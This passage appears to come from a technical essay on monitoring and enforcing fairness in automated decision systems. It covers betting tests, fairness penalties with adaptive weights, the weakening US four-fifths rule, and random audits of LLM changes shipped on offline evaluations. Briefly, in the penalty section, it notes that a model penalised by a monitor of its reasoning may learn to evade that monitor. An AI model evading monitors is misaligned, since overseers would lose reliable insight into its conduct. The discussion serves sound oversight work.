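ε = √( 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t )

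The following table shows what the two formulas give for the gap between two groups at 95% confidence.

| Decisions per group | Error at one moment | Error at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±9.4 points | ±19.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±3.0 points | ±6.4 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.9 points | ±2.1 points |

After 1,000 decisions per group, the stronger guarantee is nearly useless for a gap of a few percentage points. The formulas give wide margins because they allow for any approval rate and add the two groups' worst-case errors. The usual normal approximation would give a margin of about ±4.4 points for a single check.

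A running average also responds slowly to change. After 10,000 decisions, another 1,000 at a rate 10 percentage points lower reduce the average by only 0.9 points. Henzinger and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor for averages that keep changing and tested it on a simulated bank. In the simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 1 point and defaulting lowers it by 1, so each event changes the average score in a group of N people by 1/N.

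The monitor takes one applicant's score at a time and subtracts all the changes in the group's average since launch, which gives an estimate of the average at launch. It then takes the mean of these estimates and adds the changes back to get the current average. An update took about 3 microseconds, and the intervals matched the true gap between the groups throughout.

In a simulation, one bank maximised its returns, while another also approved creditworthy applicants from both groups at equal rates. The first bank's policy produced the fairer distribution of credit scores in the long run, although a check of lending decisions at launch would have favoured the second bank. However, the monitor needs a known rule for how much each event changes the average. Few deployments would meet this condition, because real credit scores also change for reasons that a lender never observes.

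### What a monitor can estimate

Without assumptions about the system, a monitor can report exact approval rates over any finite run, because it has observed every decision, but it cannot do this for an infinite run. Suppose a lender has so far rejected every applicant from one group. The lender may continue forever, or it may approve everyone from the millionth application onwards. The records are identical until then, but the long-run approval rate is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Cano and colleagues use a coin version of this example to prove that no monitor can estimate long-run rates without assumptions.

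Their survey of existing methods shows what an operator gains from different assumptions:

| Assumption about the system | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The observed rates so far, exactly |
| A fixed chance of approval | The chance itself and the long-run rate |
| A Markov chain with visible states | Rates over a finite number of future decisions |
| A Markov chain with hidden states, in its steady state | The long-run rate |
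| A chance that shifts by known amounts | The current chance and its average so far |

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its current one. If some states are hidden, the monitor also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps influencing the process. For example, a lender might switch, very rarely, between approving 90% and 10% of a group, with a long-run rate of 50%. A monitor that assumed a fixed chance of approval and started during a 90% period would soon report about 90% with high confidence.

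The hidden-state monitor allows for dependence between decisions, with an error bound that grows with the square root of the mixing time. With a mixing time of 10 steps, the interval for a simple rate is 9.5 times as wide as for independent decisions, so the same precision takes 90 times as much data. An operator would also rarely know the mixing time of a population of applicants. Still, a fairness certificate issued before launch also depends on the future resembling the past, and data from later decisions can't correct it.

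### Noise and repeated looks

A fairness alarm is usually meant to detect a gap between groups' underlying approval rates, which the gap observed in last week's decisions only estimates. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions per group a week and approves about half. The standard error is 1.6 points for each group's rate and 2.2 points for the gap. If the true gap is a steady 2 points and the alarm triggers at 5, random variation must add at least 3 points, or 1.34 standard errors. That happens in about 9% of weeks, or nearly five false alarms a year.

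Checking once every four weeks, on all the data from those weeks, would halve the standard error and reduce false alarms to about one every 20 years, but the operator would wait longer for real alarms. False alarms are more common with small groups. If one group had only 100 decisions a week, the standard error of the gap would be 5.2 points, and when the true gap was 2 points, the measured gap would exceed the threshold by chance in 28% of weeks.

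Replacing the fixed threshold with an ordinary significance test does not solve this, because repeated tests accumulate false alarms, as they do with reward scores. Pooling all the data collected so far only slows the accumulation. If an analyst tests the pooled data every week at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 tests and about 37% after 100, and it approaches certainty as testing continues.

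### Tests based on betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem of repeated looks with the same kind of test that Li later used on automated judges. This time the gambler, who again starts with one unit of money, bets that the system is unfair. The test takes one decision from each group at a time, with a and b equal to 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and multiplies the gambler's money by

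1 + λ(a − b)

Here λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the decisions. (The penalty weight in a reward is also written λ, but it is a different quantity.) With a stake of 0.5, the gambler's money grows by half when only the applicant from group A gets a loan and shrinks by half when only the applicant from group B does. If both groups have the same chance of approval, these events are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1.

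By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the operator checks it. An alarm set at 20 units therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% and 40%. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler's money typically grows by about 3.5% per pair of decisions, and the alarm sounds after about 90 pairs. With rates of 51% and 49%, the same stake would ruin the gambler, because one win followed by one loss leaves 75% of the money. The best stake for these rates is about 0.04, and with it the alarm takes about 7,500 pairs. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, using only past results. They prove that the average detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the rates, much as it does for CUSUM.

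Operators may want to ignore gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance. Two gamblers, one for each group, then bet that their group's lead is larger than that tolerance. Neither should be able to bet the other way, because a gap well below the tolerance would then make the gambler rich. The range of stakes in the paper appears to allow such bets.

The detection time now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the lender with 1,000 decisions per group a week sets a tolerance of 5 points and a 5% limit on false alarms. Even with ideal stakes, the test would need about a week and a half to detect a true gap of 10 points, and about 37 weeks to detect one of 6 points. The simple weekly alarm would probably detect the 6-point gap within two weeks, but it also gives nearly five false alarms a year. Statistics cannot settle what the tolerance should be or what should follow an alarm.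 *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists, among the problems for researchers and policymakers, whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because its fairness has changed.

Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone produces. They ran the permutation tests on successive batches of credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the false-alarm rate sometimes passed 50%. A corrected version halved the permitted error with each batch, which made it slower than the betting test. In another experiment, a fair model ran for 400 steps before the researchers replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit, but even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded the limit set for it.

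The researchers did not compare betting with other tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring. Their guarantee of detection also requires the gap to persist, so one that closes after a few weeks may never trigger the alarm.

Betting works well with many groups and metrics. To share a 5% false-alarm limit among 30 comparisons, the operator requires each gambler to reach 600 units instead of 20, which takes only about twice as long. The approach can also suit outside auditors who have to query a system to learn its decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops related tests designed to reach a verdict with as few queries as possible. If the system reveals its scores, an auditor can use those too, but testing the scores is only a substitute for testing the decisions.

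### FairMon

Much of the practical work is specifying which fairness metric the software should compute. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, September 2026) presents a tool for this. The operator writes an alarm condition that closely resembles the metric's mathematical definition, and the tool evaluates it on incoming data, plots the results and marks violations in red.

A demonstration of FairMon's new commands used records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Computing the tool's true-positive rates means linking each risk score to whether the person reoffended within two years. The new commands shortened the instructions for this from 30 lines to 13.

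The researchers also ran FairMon on the public database in which the European Union requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions. On Google's Play Store in December 2025, automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden. The researchers suggest that the number of fluent moderators may explain differences between languages, but they did not test this. The share of automated decisions also does not show whether the decisions were right.

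FairMon raises an alarm when an estimated rate crosses a threshold, without accounting for the error in the estimate. When data are scarce, the operator can pull the estimate towards a starting value p with weight k, using (approvals + k × p) / (decisions + k). With p = 50% and k = 100, eight approvals in ten decisions give an estimate of 53% instead of 80%. This reduces early noise but does not hold false alarms to a set rate, and the evaluation did not measure false alarms or missed drift. The tool makes monitoring easier to set up, but an operator who used its simple threshold for the weekly check above would still get nearly five false alarms a year. FairMon could probably compute a betting test as well, since the gambler's money is also a running number.

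### Late outcomes and wrong group labels

True-positive rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known. Henzinger and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that outcomes can lag behind decisions, but for simplicity they assume that both arrive together. Davis and colleagues had to leave out operations from the last quarter of 2023 to allow time for follow-up. With a two-year outcome like the one for COMPAS, today's decisions can't be fully evaluated for two years, however good the statistical test is.

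Using only the outcomes known so far can be misleading. If someone reoffends after three months, the outcome is known at once, but it takes the full two years to establish that someone did not reoffend. Recent data therefore contain only reoffenders, and a monitor cannot yet compute a false-positive rate from them. If outcomes also arrive faster for one group than for another, the delay alone can create an apparent gap between the groups. The operator can avoid this by comparing people after the same length of follow-up, but the alarm will then come later.

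The monitor also needs group labels, which operators sometimes have to guess, for instance by estimating race from surname and address. Suppose two groups are equally large and 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Each labelled group is then 80% one real group and 20% the other, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If a better labelling method cuts the errors to 10%, the measured gap rises to 8 points, which looks exactly like fairness drift even though nobody's treatment has changed.

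Mislabelling group membership shrinks the measured gap between groups more when one group is small. If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants and 20% of each group is mislabelled, only 31% of the people labelled as members of the smaller group belong to it. A 10-point gap then appears as 2.8 points.

When the labelling method changes, the operator should also apply the new method to the reference period, so that both sides of the comparison contain the same kind of error. The operator can estimate how many labels are wrong from a sample of people who report their own group. If the two groups are the same size and 20% of labels are wrong at random, dividing the measured gap by 0.6 gives the true gap on average. But the division magnifies the noise, raising the standard error in the weekly example from 2.2 to 3.7 points. The correction fails if the errors are not random, for instance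 if the method mislabels people mainly in richer neighbourhoods, where approval is more likely.

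## The case for putting fairness into the reward as a penalty

A fairness monitor can reveal a gap between groups, sometimes only after months, but the gap remains until someone changes the system. Advocates of fairness penalties would rather train the system to stay fair by subtracting from the reward whenever a fairness metric is worse than an allowed level. This discourages policies that widen the gap. If the system keeps training after launch, as Cursor's code editor does, the correction can begin with the next update.

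Cano and colleagues describe another way to keep a system fair, which is to override some of the policy's decisions without changing the policy. Applied to lending, their simplest version would approve the next applicant from a group whenever the group's approval rate so far was at or below a target, and reject the applicant otherwise. This holds the rate close to the target but ignores who would repay. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the rate stays close to the target, but it lets training search for the way to close the gap that least reduces the rest of the reward, for example by relying less on information that predicts repayment poorly in one group.

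### The penalised reward

The reward with a fairness penalty is

reward = utility − λ × max(0, gap − τ)

Utility is the system's reward before the penalty, such as a lender's profit. The gap is the fairness metric, τ is the threshold and λ is the penalty weight. A gap of τ or less incurs no penalty. The gap can only be measured across many decisions, so the software has to compute it over a batch and apply the penalty to the decisions in that batch. Developers can penalise other measurements in the same way, including a monitor's assessment of a model's reasoning or conduct, though the model may then learn to evade the monitor.

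Suppose a lender can use either of two policies. Policy A has a utility of 100 and a gap of 12 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. Policy B has a utility of 97 and a gap of 4 points. With τ = 5, A is 7 points over the threshold and scores 100 − 7λ, while B has no penalty and scores 97. Training therefore favours B when λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The threshold τ is a limit in percentage points, and people outside the company can debate it. The weight λ is the amount of utility the developer will give up to remove one point of excess gap. A sensible value for λ depends on the scale of the utility and on the policies available. If the lender counted profit in cents instead of dollars, λ would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect, but τ would still be 5.

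A penalty weight can also become outdated. If A's utility drifts up to 104, B wins only when 7λ is more than 7, so λ must now be more than 1. If a lender had fixed λ at 0.5, A would score 100.5 against B's 97, and training would switch to A, the policy with the 12-point gap. This would happen without anyone changing λ or τ, and a dashboard of the total reward would show an improvement of 3.5 points.

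How easily λ fails depends on how the developer chose it. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes two approaches to training predictive models. One retrains the model with a series of candidate weights and keeps the smallest that satisfies the fairness constraint. The other uses a single large weight. With candidates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the first approach would give the lender a λ of 0.5, which fails as soon as A's utility passes 100.5. With a λ of 10, B would score higher than A until A's utility passed 167. But B would also score higher than a policy with a utility of 106 and a gap of 6 points, which many lenders and perhaps some regulators would prefer to B.

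The shape of the penalty also affects how much of a gap remains. One of that paper's experiments penalizes the squared differences between groups' average scores. Halving a difference removes three-quarters of its penalty, so removing the rest improves the reward only slightly, and a small gap can persist at any fixed weight. Under the formula above, each point of reduction in the gap lowers the penalty by the same amount until the gap reaches τ.

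### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Instead of choosing a price, a developer can state the limit and let the software find the price. The aim is then to maximise utility subject to the constraint that the gap is no larger than τ. After each round of training, the software measures the gap and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (gap − τ))

The weight λ rises while the gap is above the threshold and falls while the gap is below it. The step size η controls how fast λ moves. This method is dual ascent, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. With η = 0.05, A's 12-point gap raises λ by 0.35 per step, and B's 4-point gap lowers it by 0.05. The following table starts just after A's utility has drifted up to 104.

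| Updates so far | λ | A's score | B's score | Policy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100.50 | 97 | A |
| 1 | 0.85 | 98.05 | 97 | A |
| 2 | 1.20 | 95.60 | 97 | B |
| 6 | 1.00 | 97.00 | 97 | B (tie) |
| 7 | 0.95 | 97.35 | 97 | A |
| 8 | 1.30 | 94.90 | 97 | B |

The rule restores B in two steps. The weight λ then decays until A returns, and after that A is in use for one step in every eight. The average gap over a cycle is exactly 5 points, because λ ends each cycle at the value where it began, so the excesses and shortfalls cancel out. The rule therefore enforces the threshold on average, but anyone who applies while A is in use still faces a 12-point gap.

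Practitioners often damp such swings by clipping λ to a fixed range. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) does this when penalising the gap in performance between genders in a model that recognises emotions in speech. It measures the gap on separate data and keeps λ between zero and a maximum. The paper argues that a fixed weight is often unsuitable because a model should learn its basic task before fairness pressure increases. Under the paper's formula, once the gap is below the threshold, λ keeps falling until it reaches zero, which is how A returns in the example, although the paper describes the updates as becoming small or stopping at that point.

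Clipping limits the swings in λ without necessarily helping the applicants. If the lender capped λ at 1.05, A would return every third step instead of every eighth, and the average gap would rise to 6.7 points. A cap below 1 would keep A permanently. A floor above 1 would keep B, but the lender would have to know in advance how large λ must be, which the rule was supposed to find.

Lowering η is another common remedy. With η = 0.01, λ moves in smaller steps, but A still takes one step in eight, and B's first return takes eight steps instead of two. Letting λ fall more slowly than it rises works better. If λ rose with η = 0.05 and fell with η = 0.01, A would return for only one step in 36, and the average gap would be 4.2 points, but λ would stay high for longer after A's advantage had disappeared.

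The cycle occurs partly because the lender has only two policies. If it could use A for a randomly chosen eighth of applicants and B for the rest, the gap would be exactly 5 points at every step, so λ would stop changing. A policy that training can change gradually may settle at a similar compromise.

Late measurements make the swings worse. If the software received each gap measurement four steps late, A would stay in use for five steps before λ rose enough to remove it. λ would then keep rising to 2.5 because the measurements were outdated, and B would stay in use for 35 steps. True-positive rates depend on outcomes that arrive late, so a self-adjusting penalty on them could respond to a policy that the lender had already replaced.

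### Results from reinforcement learning

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) tracked a self-adjusting weight, λ, in simulations of long-term fairness that covered 12 combinations of two learning agents and six fairness constraints. In eight combinations, λ fell to its floor and stayed at or near it because the policy satisfied the constraint early. In three, λ rose to its cap and stayed there for all or most of the remaining run. In the last, λ reached its cap by episode 545, then moved back and forth between floor and cap for the rest of deployment, spending about half of all episodes at the cap.

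The four combinations in which λ oscillated or ended high all had constraints on the groups' wealth. The other eight had constraints on true-positive rates or total credit. Delay is a plausible explanation, since a lender can change its approvals immediately but differences in wealth take time to shrink. Operators should treat a weight stuck at its cap as a warning, because it suggests that the gap is still too large even at the highest weight they allow.

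A fixed weight can also work well if it is large enough. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulated lending and penalised any gap in true-positive rates above 2.5 percentage points. It subtracted the penalty from the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. As the weight rose through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10, the gap fell from 30 points to 2. The policy met the limit at weights of 5 and 10. A weight of 4 just missed it but earned a higher average reward. Choosing the smallest successful weight, 5, would leave little room for drift.

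*AdaFair-MARL* (2025) makes a stronger case for self-adjusting weights. Its agents work as a team, and fairness means sharing the work evenly. The developer sets a threshold for the minimum level of fairness, so a higher value is stricter, the opposite of τ above. At every threshold tested, the self-adjusting method met it 99% to 100% of the time. But task success fell from 93% at a threshold of 0.55 to 86% at 0.85, averaged over five runs.

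With fixed penalties, by contrast, agents could specialise, earn more from the task and accept the penalty, much as policy A does when λ is too low. The paper says that a fixed weight offers no guarantee, however the developer chooses it. That is true, but the lending simulation shows that a large enough fixed weight can meet a limit. At the strictest threshold, the self-adjusting weight was stuck at 20 in every run. This is hard to reconcile with near-perfect compliance, since a rule of this kind lowers the weight whenever the agents do better than the target.

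When training from human feedback, developers can apply the penalty to the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes a method called FARO, which trains the reward model to minimize the sum of two terms. The first is the usual error in predicting which answer people prefer, and the second is λ times a measure of how much the predicted preferences differ between demographic groups. This measure is zero when the model satisfies the fairness constraints. Training also adjusts λ to increase the sum, so λ grows wherever a violation persists.

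Ordinary fairness metrics count decisions, and a count does not change smoothly when training changes the model slightly, so FARO replaces the counts with smooth approximations. FARO also has to deal with heavy computation, because the number of pairwise comparisons in the metrics grows with the square of the number of items.

The paper offers mathematical certificates of fairness for the reward model. But a chatbot trained with a fair reward model may still serve some groups worse than others, so an operator would also have to measure fairness in the chatbot's answers.

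### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

A self-adjusting weight leaves developers with one main decision, the threshold. They can base it on a legal convention, the noise in the metric, the relative harm of different errors or a negotiation.

The best-known legal convention is the American four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 240 of 1,000 from another, the ratio of the selection rates is exactly 0.80 and the employer passes. Selecting one fewer person from the second group would mean failing. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the ratio, about 0.69 to 0.93, is too wide to establish whether the employer's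 underlying ratio is below 0.80.

The rule sets a minimum ratio between selection rates, so a penalty with τ fixed at 6 points would match it only while the highest rate stayed at 30%. The developer can avoid this by penalising the ratio directly, with λ × max(0, 0.80 − ratio).

Federal support for the rule has weakened sharply since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order's aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Under disparate-impact liability, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has stopped investigations based on disparate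 impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. The opinion argues that liability for statistical disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid those disparities. It would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

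This argument threatens fairness penalties more than fairness monitors. According to the opinion, even an apparently neutral action counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. A penalty on the racial gap in a hiring model arguably has that purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as evidence of intent, so measuring the gap seems safer.

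Employers have long faced a version of this risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

The opinion does not change the law, however. Crowell & Moring note that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Congress wrote the test for these claims into the statute in 1991, and the statute contains no 80% figure. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with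 less impact.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its own version of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to take final action in November 2026, with the withdrawal taking effect in January 2027. By October, the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines were never binding regulations for private employers, since, by the EEOC's own account, it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

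Other agencies have made similar changes. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Education Department has rescinded its rule on disparate impact in schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

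As of late 2026, the main federal enforcer of the four-fifths rule, which is a guideline, no longer uses it to open investigations and intends to withdraw it. The rule can still matter as evidence in private lawsuits, and National Law Review reports that a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards. A legal convention is weak as a threshold because it can gain or lose authority without any change in the harm to applicants.

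The data needed for a fairness penalty may also become scarcer, because a separate EEOC proposal would end the Guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex.

### Noise, costs and negotiation

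A developer can base the threshold on the noise in the metric instead of on legal convention. For the lender with 1,000 decisions per group a week, a threshold of two standard errors would be about 4.5 percentage points. If both groups had the same underlying approval rate, chance would push the gap past it in about 5% of weeks.

The weakness is that the threshold then depends on the amount of data rather than on the harm. A lender with 100 decisions per group a week would get a threshold of 14 points, and one with 100,000 would get 0.45. A 10-point gap at the smaller lender would incur no penalty, although its applicants would be no better off than applicants facing the same gap at the larger one.

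A threshold can instead reflect how bad it is to correct a harmless gap compared with leaving a harmful one. Suppose the first lender's true gap is equally likely to be 2 points, which is harmless, or 8 points, which is harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is halfway between, at 5 points. It falls to about 3.2 points if leaving a harmful gap is nine times as bad as correcting a harmless one, and rises to about 6.8 if the reverse is true.

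This method makes the trade-off explicit, but its inputs are often guesses. In the case where the threshold is 3.2 points, reducing the initial probability of a harmful gap from 50% to 10% would raise the threshold back to 5 points. The lender bears the cost of an unnecessary correction, while applicants bear most of the harm from an uncorrected gap. A lender that estimates both therefore has an incentive to choose figures that favour a loose threshold.

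A company can negotiate a threshold with a regulator, as Meta did with the US Justice Department over the delivery of housing advertisements, or with representatives of the people affected. An agreed threshold can have more legitimacy than one the company chose alone, and the other side can check whether the company meets it. But the result also depends on bargaining power and on what the company says is technically feasible, and groups left out of the negotiation may get no threshold at all. The parties can reduce the risk of an outdated threshold by setting a date to renegotiate it and requiring the company to disclose how λ has changed in the meantime. A steadily rising λ would show that the limit was becoming harder to meet.

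## The case for random checks against real outcomes

Operators cannot tell from scores and decisions alone that a chatbot is solving fewer customers' problems or that a lender is picking worse borrowers. Advocates of randomised audits therefore want operators to measure the true outcome in some cases for as long as the system runs, because the link between score and outcome can weaken at any time. They want these cases chosen at random because staff tend to investigate low scores, and so would miss failures that a misleading score rates highly.

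*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this argument for companies that keep changing a product built on a language model. Teams at Spotify, where Schultzberg works, can check a change in two ways. An offline evaluation runs the new version on a fixed set of sample tasks, and an automated judge often grades the answers. An A/B test gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Offline evaluations take hours and A/B tests often take days or weeks (Schultzberg's shorter account, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, 2026), so teams would like to skip the A/B tests.

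### A rule for shipping, killing or testing

Schultzberg's running example is a hypothetical customer-support agent. The offline evaluation measures how often its replies resolve a ticket correctly under company policy. The true outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved without a transfer to a human or another contact within seven days. Each change to the agent has an effect on the offline evaluation and an effect on the true outcome, both measured in percentage points.

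The team starts with 200 past changes for which it measured both effects. The average change gained 0.5 points on the evaluation and 0.05 points online. With the example's figures, the prediction for a new change is

expected online effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (evaluation gain − 0.5)

The true online effects scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, and Schultzberg assumes the scatter is normally distributed.

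Under the rule, the team ships a change without an A/B test only if there is at most a 10% chance that it fails to help users, and drops a change without a test only if there is at most a 10% chance that it would have helped. An evaluation gain of 2.94 points predicts an online gain of 0.28 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero and leaves a 10% chance that the change has no benefit or does harm. The team therefore ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points, drops those that lose at least 3.02, and runs an A/B test on the rest. With these thresholds, it ships 14% of changes and drops 6% without a test.

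The 10% limit is the failure rate for changes that just meet the threshold. Most shipped changes are well above the threshold, so on average about 5% fail to help. Schultzberg warns that this average rises toward 10% if teams keep adjusting a change until it just passes.

Noise makes the link between evaluation effects and online effects look weaker than it is. In the example, the evaluation explains 60% of the variation in true online effects, but a simple calculation from past results would give 24%. Noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in measured evaluation effects and half of the variance in measured online effects, so the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24%. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise variances. A team that skipped this step might wrongly abandon a useful evaluation.

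### How outcomes disappear after deployment

Once the team adopts the rule, it measures online effects only for changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. Suppose half of the changes above 2.94 begin to harm users. The A/B test results below that threshold can stay exactly the same, so no statistical test on the team's records can detect the shift. Schultzberg proves that the same test data are compatible with any rate of harm among shipped changes, from 0% to 100%. The proof keeps the distribution of effects below the threshold fixed and replaces the distribution above it with an arbitrary one.

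Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they turn away. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school admissions, hiring, health care and criminal justice as other examples. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

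Schultzberg's case is milder in one respect, because the shipping rule depends only on a recorded score, while a loan officer may reject people for reasons that no record contains. The team can use the changes it still tests to estimate the relationship above the threshold if the same straight line continues there, but the team cannot check whether it does.

The rule can also be wrong from the first day. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of changes came from a hidden group in which the evaluation was only weakly linked to the outcome. The team's estimate of the overall link was nearly right, but 26% of the changes it shipped failed to help, when the rule was supposed to keep that share to 10% or less. Checks on past data can miss such a group if nobody knows which changes belong to it.

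The remedy is to run an A/B test on a random share of the changes that would otherwise ship without one. This share is the audit rate. Because the team picks the audited changes at random, their results estimate the effect of all the changes above the threshold. In the example, the audited changes should improve the online outcome by 0.38 points on average, and the team can set an alarm for a shortfall. Schultzberg uses a sequential test from the same family as the betting tests, designed to limit false alarms however often the team checks. A team that also worries about rejecting good changes can audit some of those it would have rejected.

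The US Internal Revenue Service has long used both targeted and random audits. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it runs operational audits to collect tax from people it suspects of underpaying, and separately audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and find new kinds of non-compliance. Targeted audits would serve these last two purposes poorly because they mostly cover the kinds of non-compliance the agency already looks for.

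The random sample has to come from the cases on which the system acts. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that replace laboratory experiments in a search for good designs. Two of its models had almost the same error rate on randomly chosen candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. But when each model picked the designs, one never failed and the other always did, because the second model's errors were among the candidates it rated highest. This is a strong objection to spreading audits evenly over all candidates. Schultzberg's audits largely avoid the problem because they sample only changes above the shipping threshold.

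### How much auditing is enough

Schultzberg simulated a break in the link between evaluation and outcome. The simulation runs in epochs, each a round of 150 candidate changes, after which the software re-estimates the link. Up to the seventh epoch, a larger true gain on the evaluation predicts a larger gain for users. From then on, each point of evaluation gain beyond 2 lowers the expected online effect by 0.08 points, as might happen if developers had learned to target the judge's scores.

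Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes per epoch, but the share that failed to help rose from under 6% to 31%, or about six per epoch. An alarm on the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of runs, although a few of the affected changes fell in the tested range.

With an audit rate of 0.4, an alarm on the audited changes detected the break in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 epochs. It went off falsely before the break in 2.5% of runs. Once the alarm sounded, the team went back to testing every change, and harmful changes shipped after the break fell from 59 per run to 23.

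Schultzberg also tried re-estimating the relationship with the audit results added to the data, but without an alarm. This reduced the harmful changes to 31 per run, but 36% of the changes that still shipped were harmful. After the break, even the best possible rule based on evaluation scores alone would have had a failure rate of 21%, so a better estimate could not have fixed the rule. Audit results are more useful for testing the rule than for tuning it.

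Schultzberg simulated no audit rate below 0.4 and does not say which rate is best, arguing that any rate above zero allows the same test and that a higher one mainly makes it faster. In a rough calculation, a team with an audit rate of 0.4 audits about 8 of the 19 changes per epoch, and the alarm typically needs about 27 audits. At a rate of 0.1, collecting 27 audits would take about 14 epochs, during which the team would ship more than 80 harmful changes, compared with about 20 at a rate of 0.4. The lower rate would save six A/B tests per epoch. The rule saves about 28 tests per epoch, so even an audit rate of 0.4 gives up less than a third of the saving.

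These figures apply to a sudden and severe break. If the link weakened slowly, the first audited changes would fall only slightly short of their predicted effect, so the alarm would probably take longer to trigger.

Some audits need fewer cases because a single failure is informative. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand the research that AI systems do for them. If a quarter of the projects would fail such a check, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the chance is 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The support team could not rely on a single failure, because about 5% of its shipped changes fail to help even when the rule works, and a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, about as large as the effects it measures.

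Very low error limits require far more audits. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of automatic approvals are fraudulent, a bank would have to audit about 3,000 random approvals and find no fraud. Drift also makes old audit results less useful. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined a limit of 0.1% on one dataset, assuming that audits found no errors. If the error rate could rise by 5% of the limit in each period, only 2.1% of the combinations of audit rate, delay and other conditions could support automation. At 10% of the limit, none could. A bank with such a strict limit would need a steady supply of new audits, and in some conditions it should not automate approvals.

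### Judges that misread only the new version

An evaluation can also mislead when the automated judge makes different errors on the old and new versions. If its error rates are the same on both, the errors only shrink the measured difference. For example, if the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones on both versions, a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7, and a team can correct for that.

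Schultzberg then lowers the judge's sensitivity by three points for the new version, perhaps because the judge is unfamiliar with the new style. The following table shows the worked example.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
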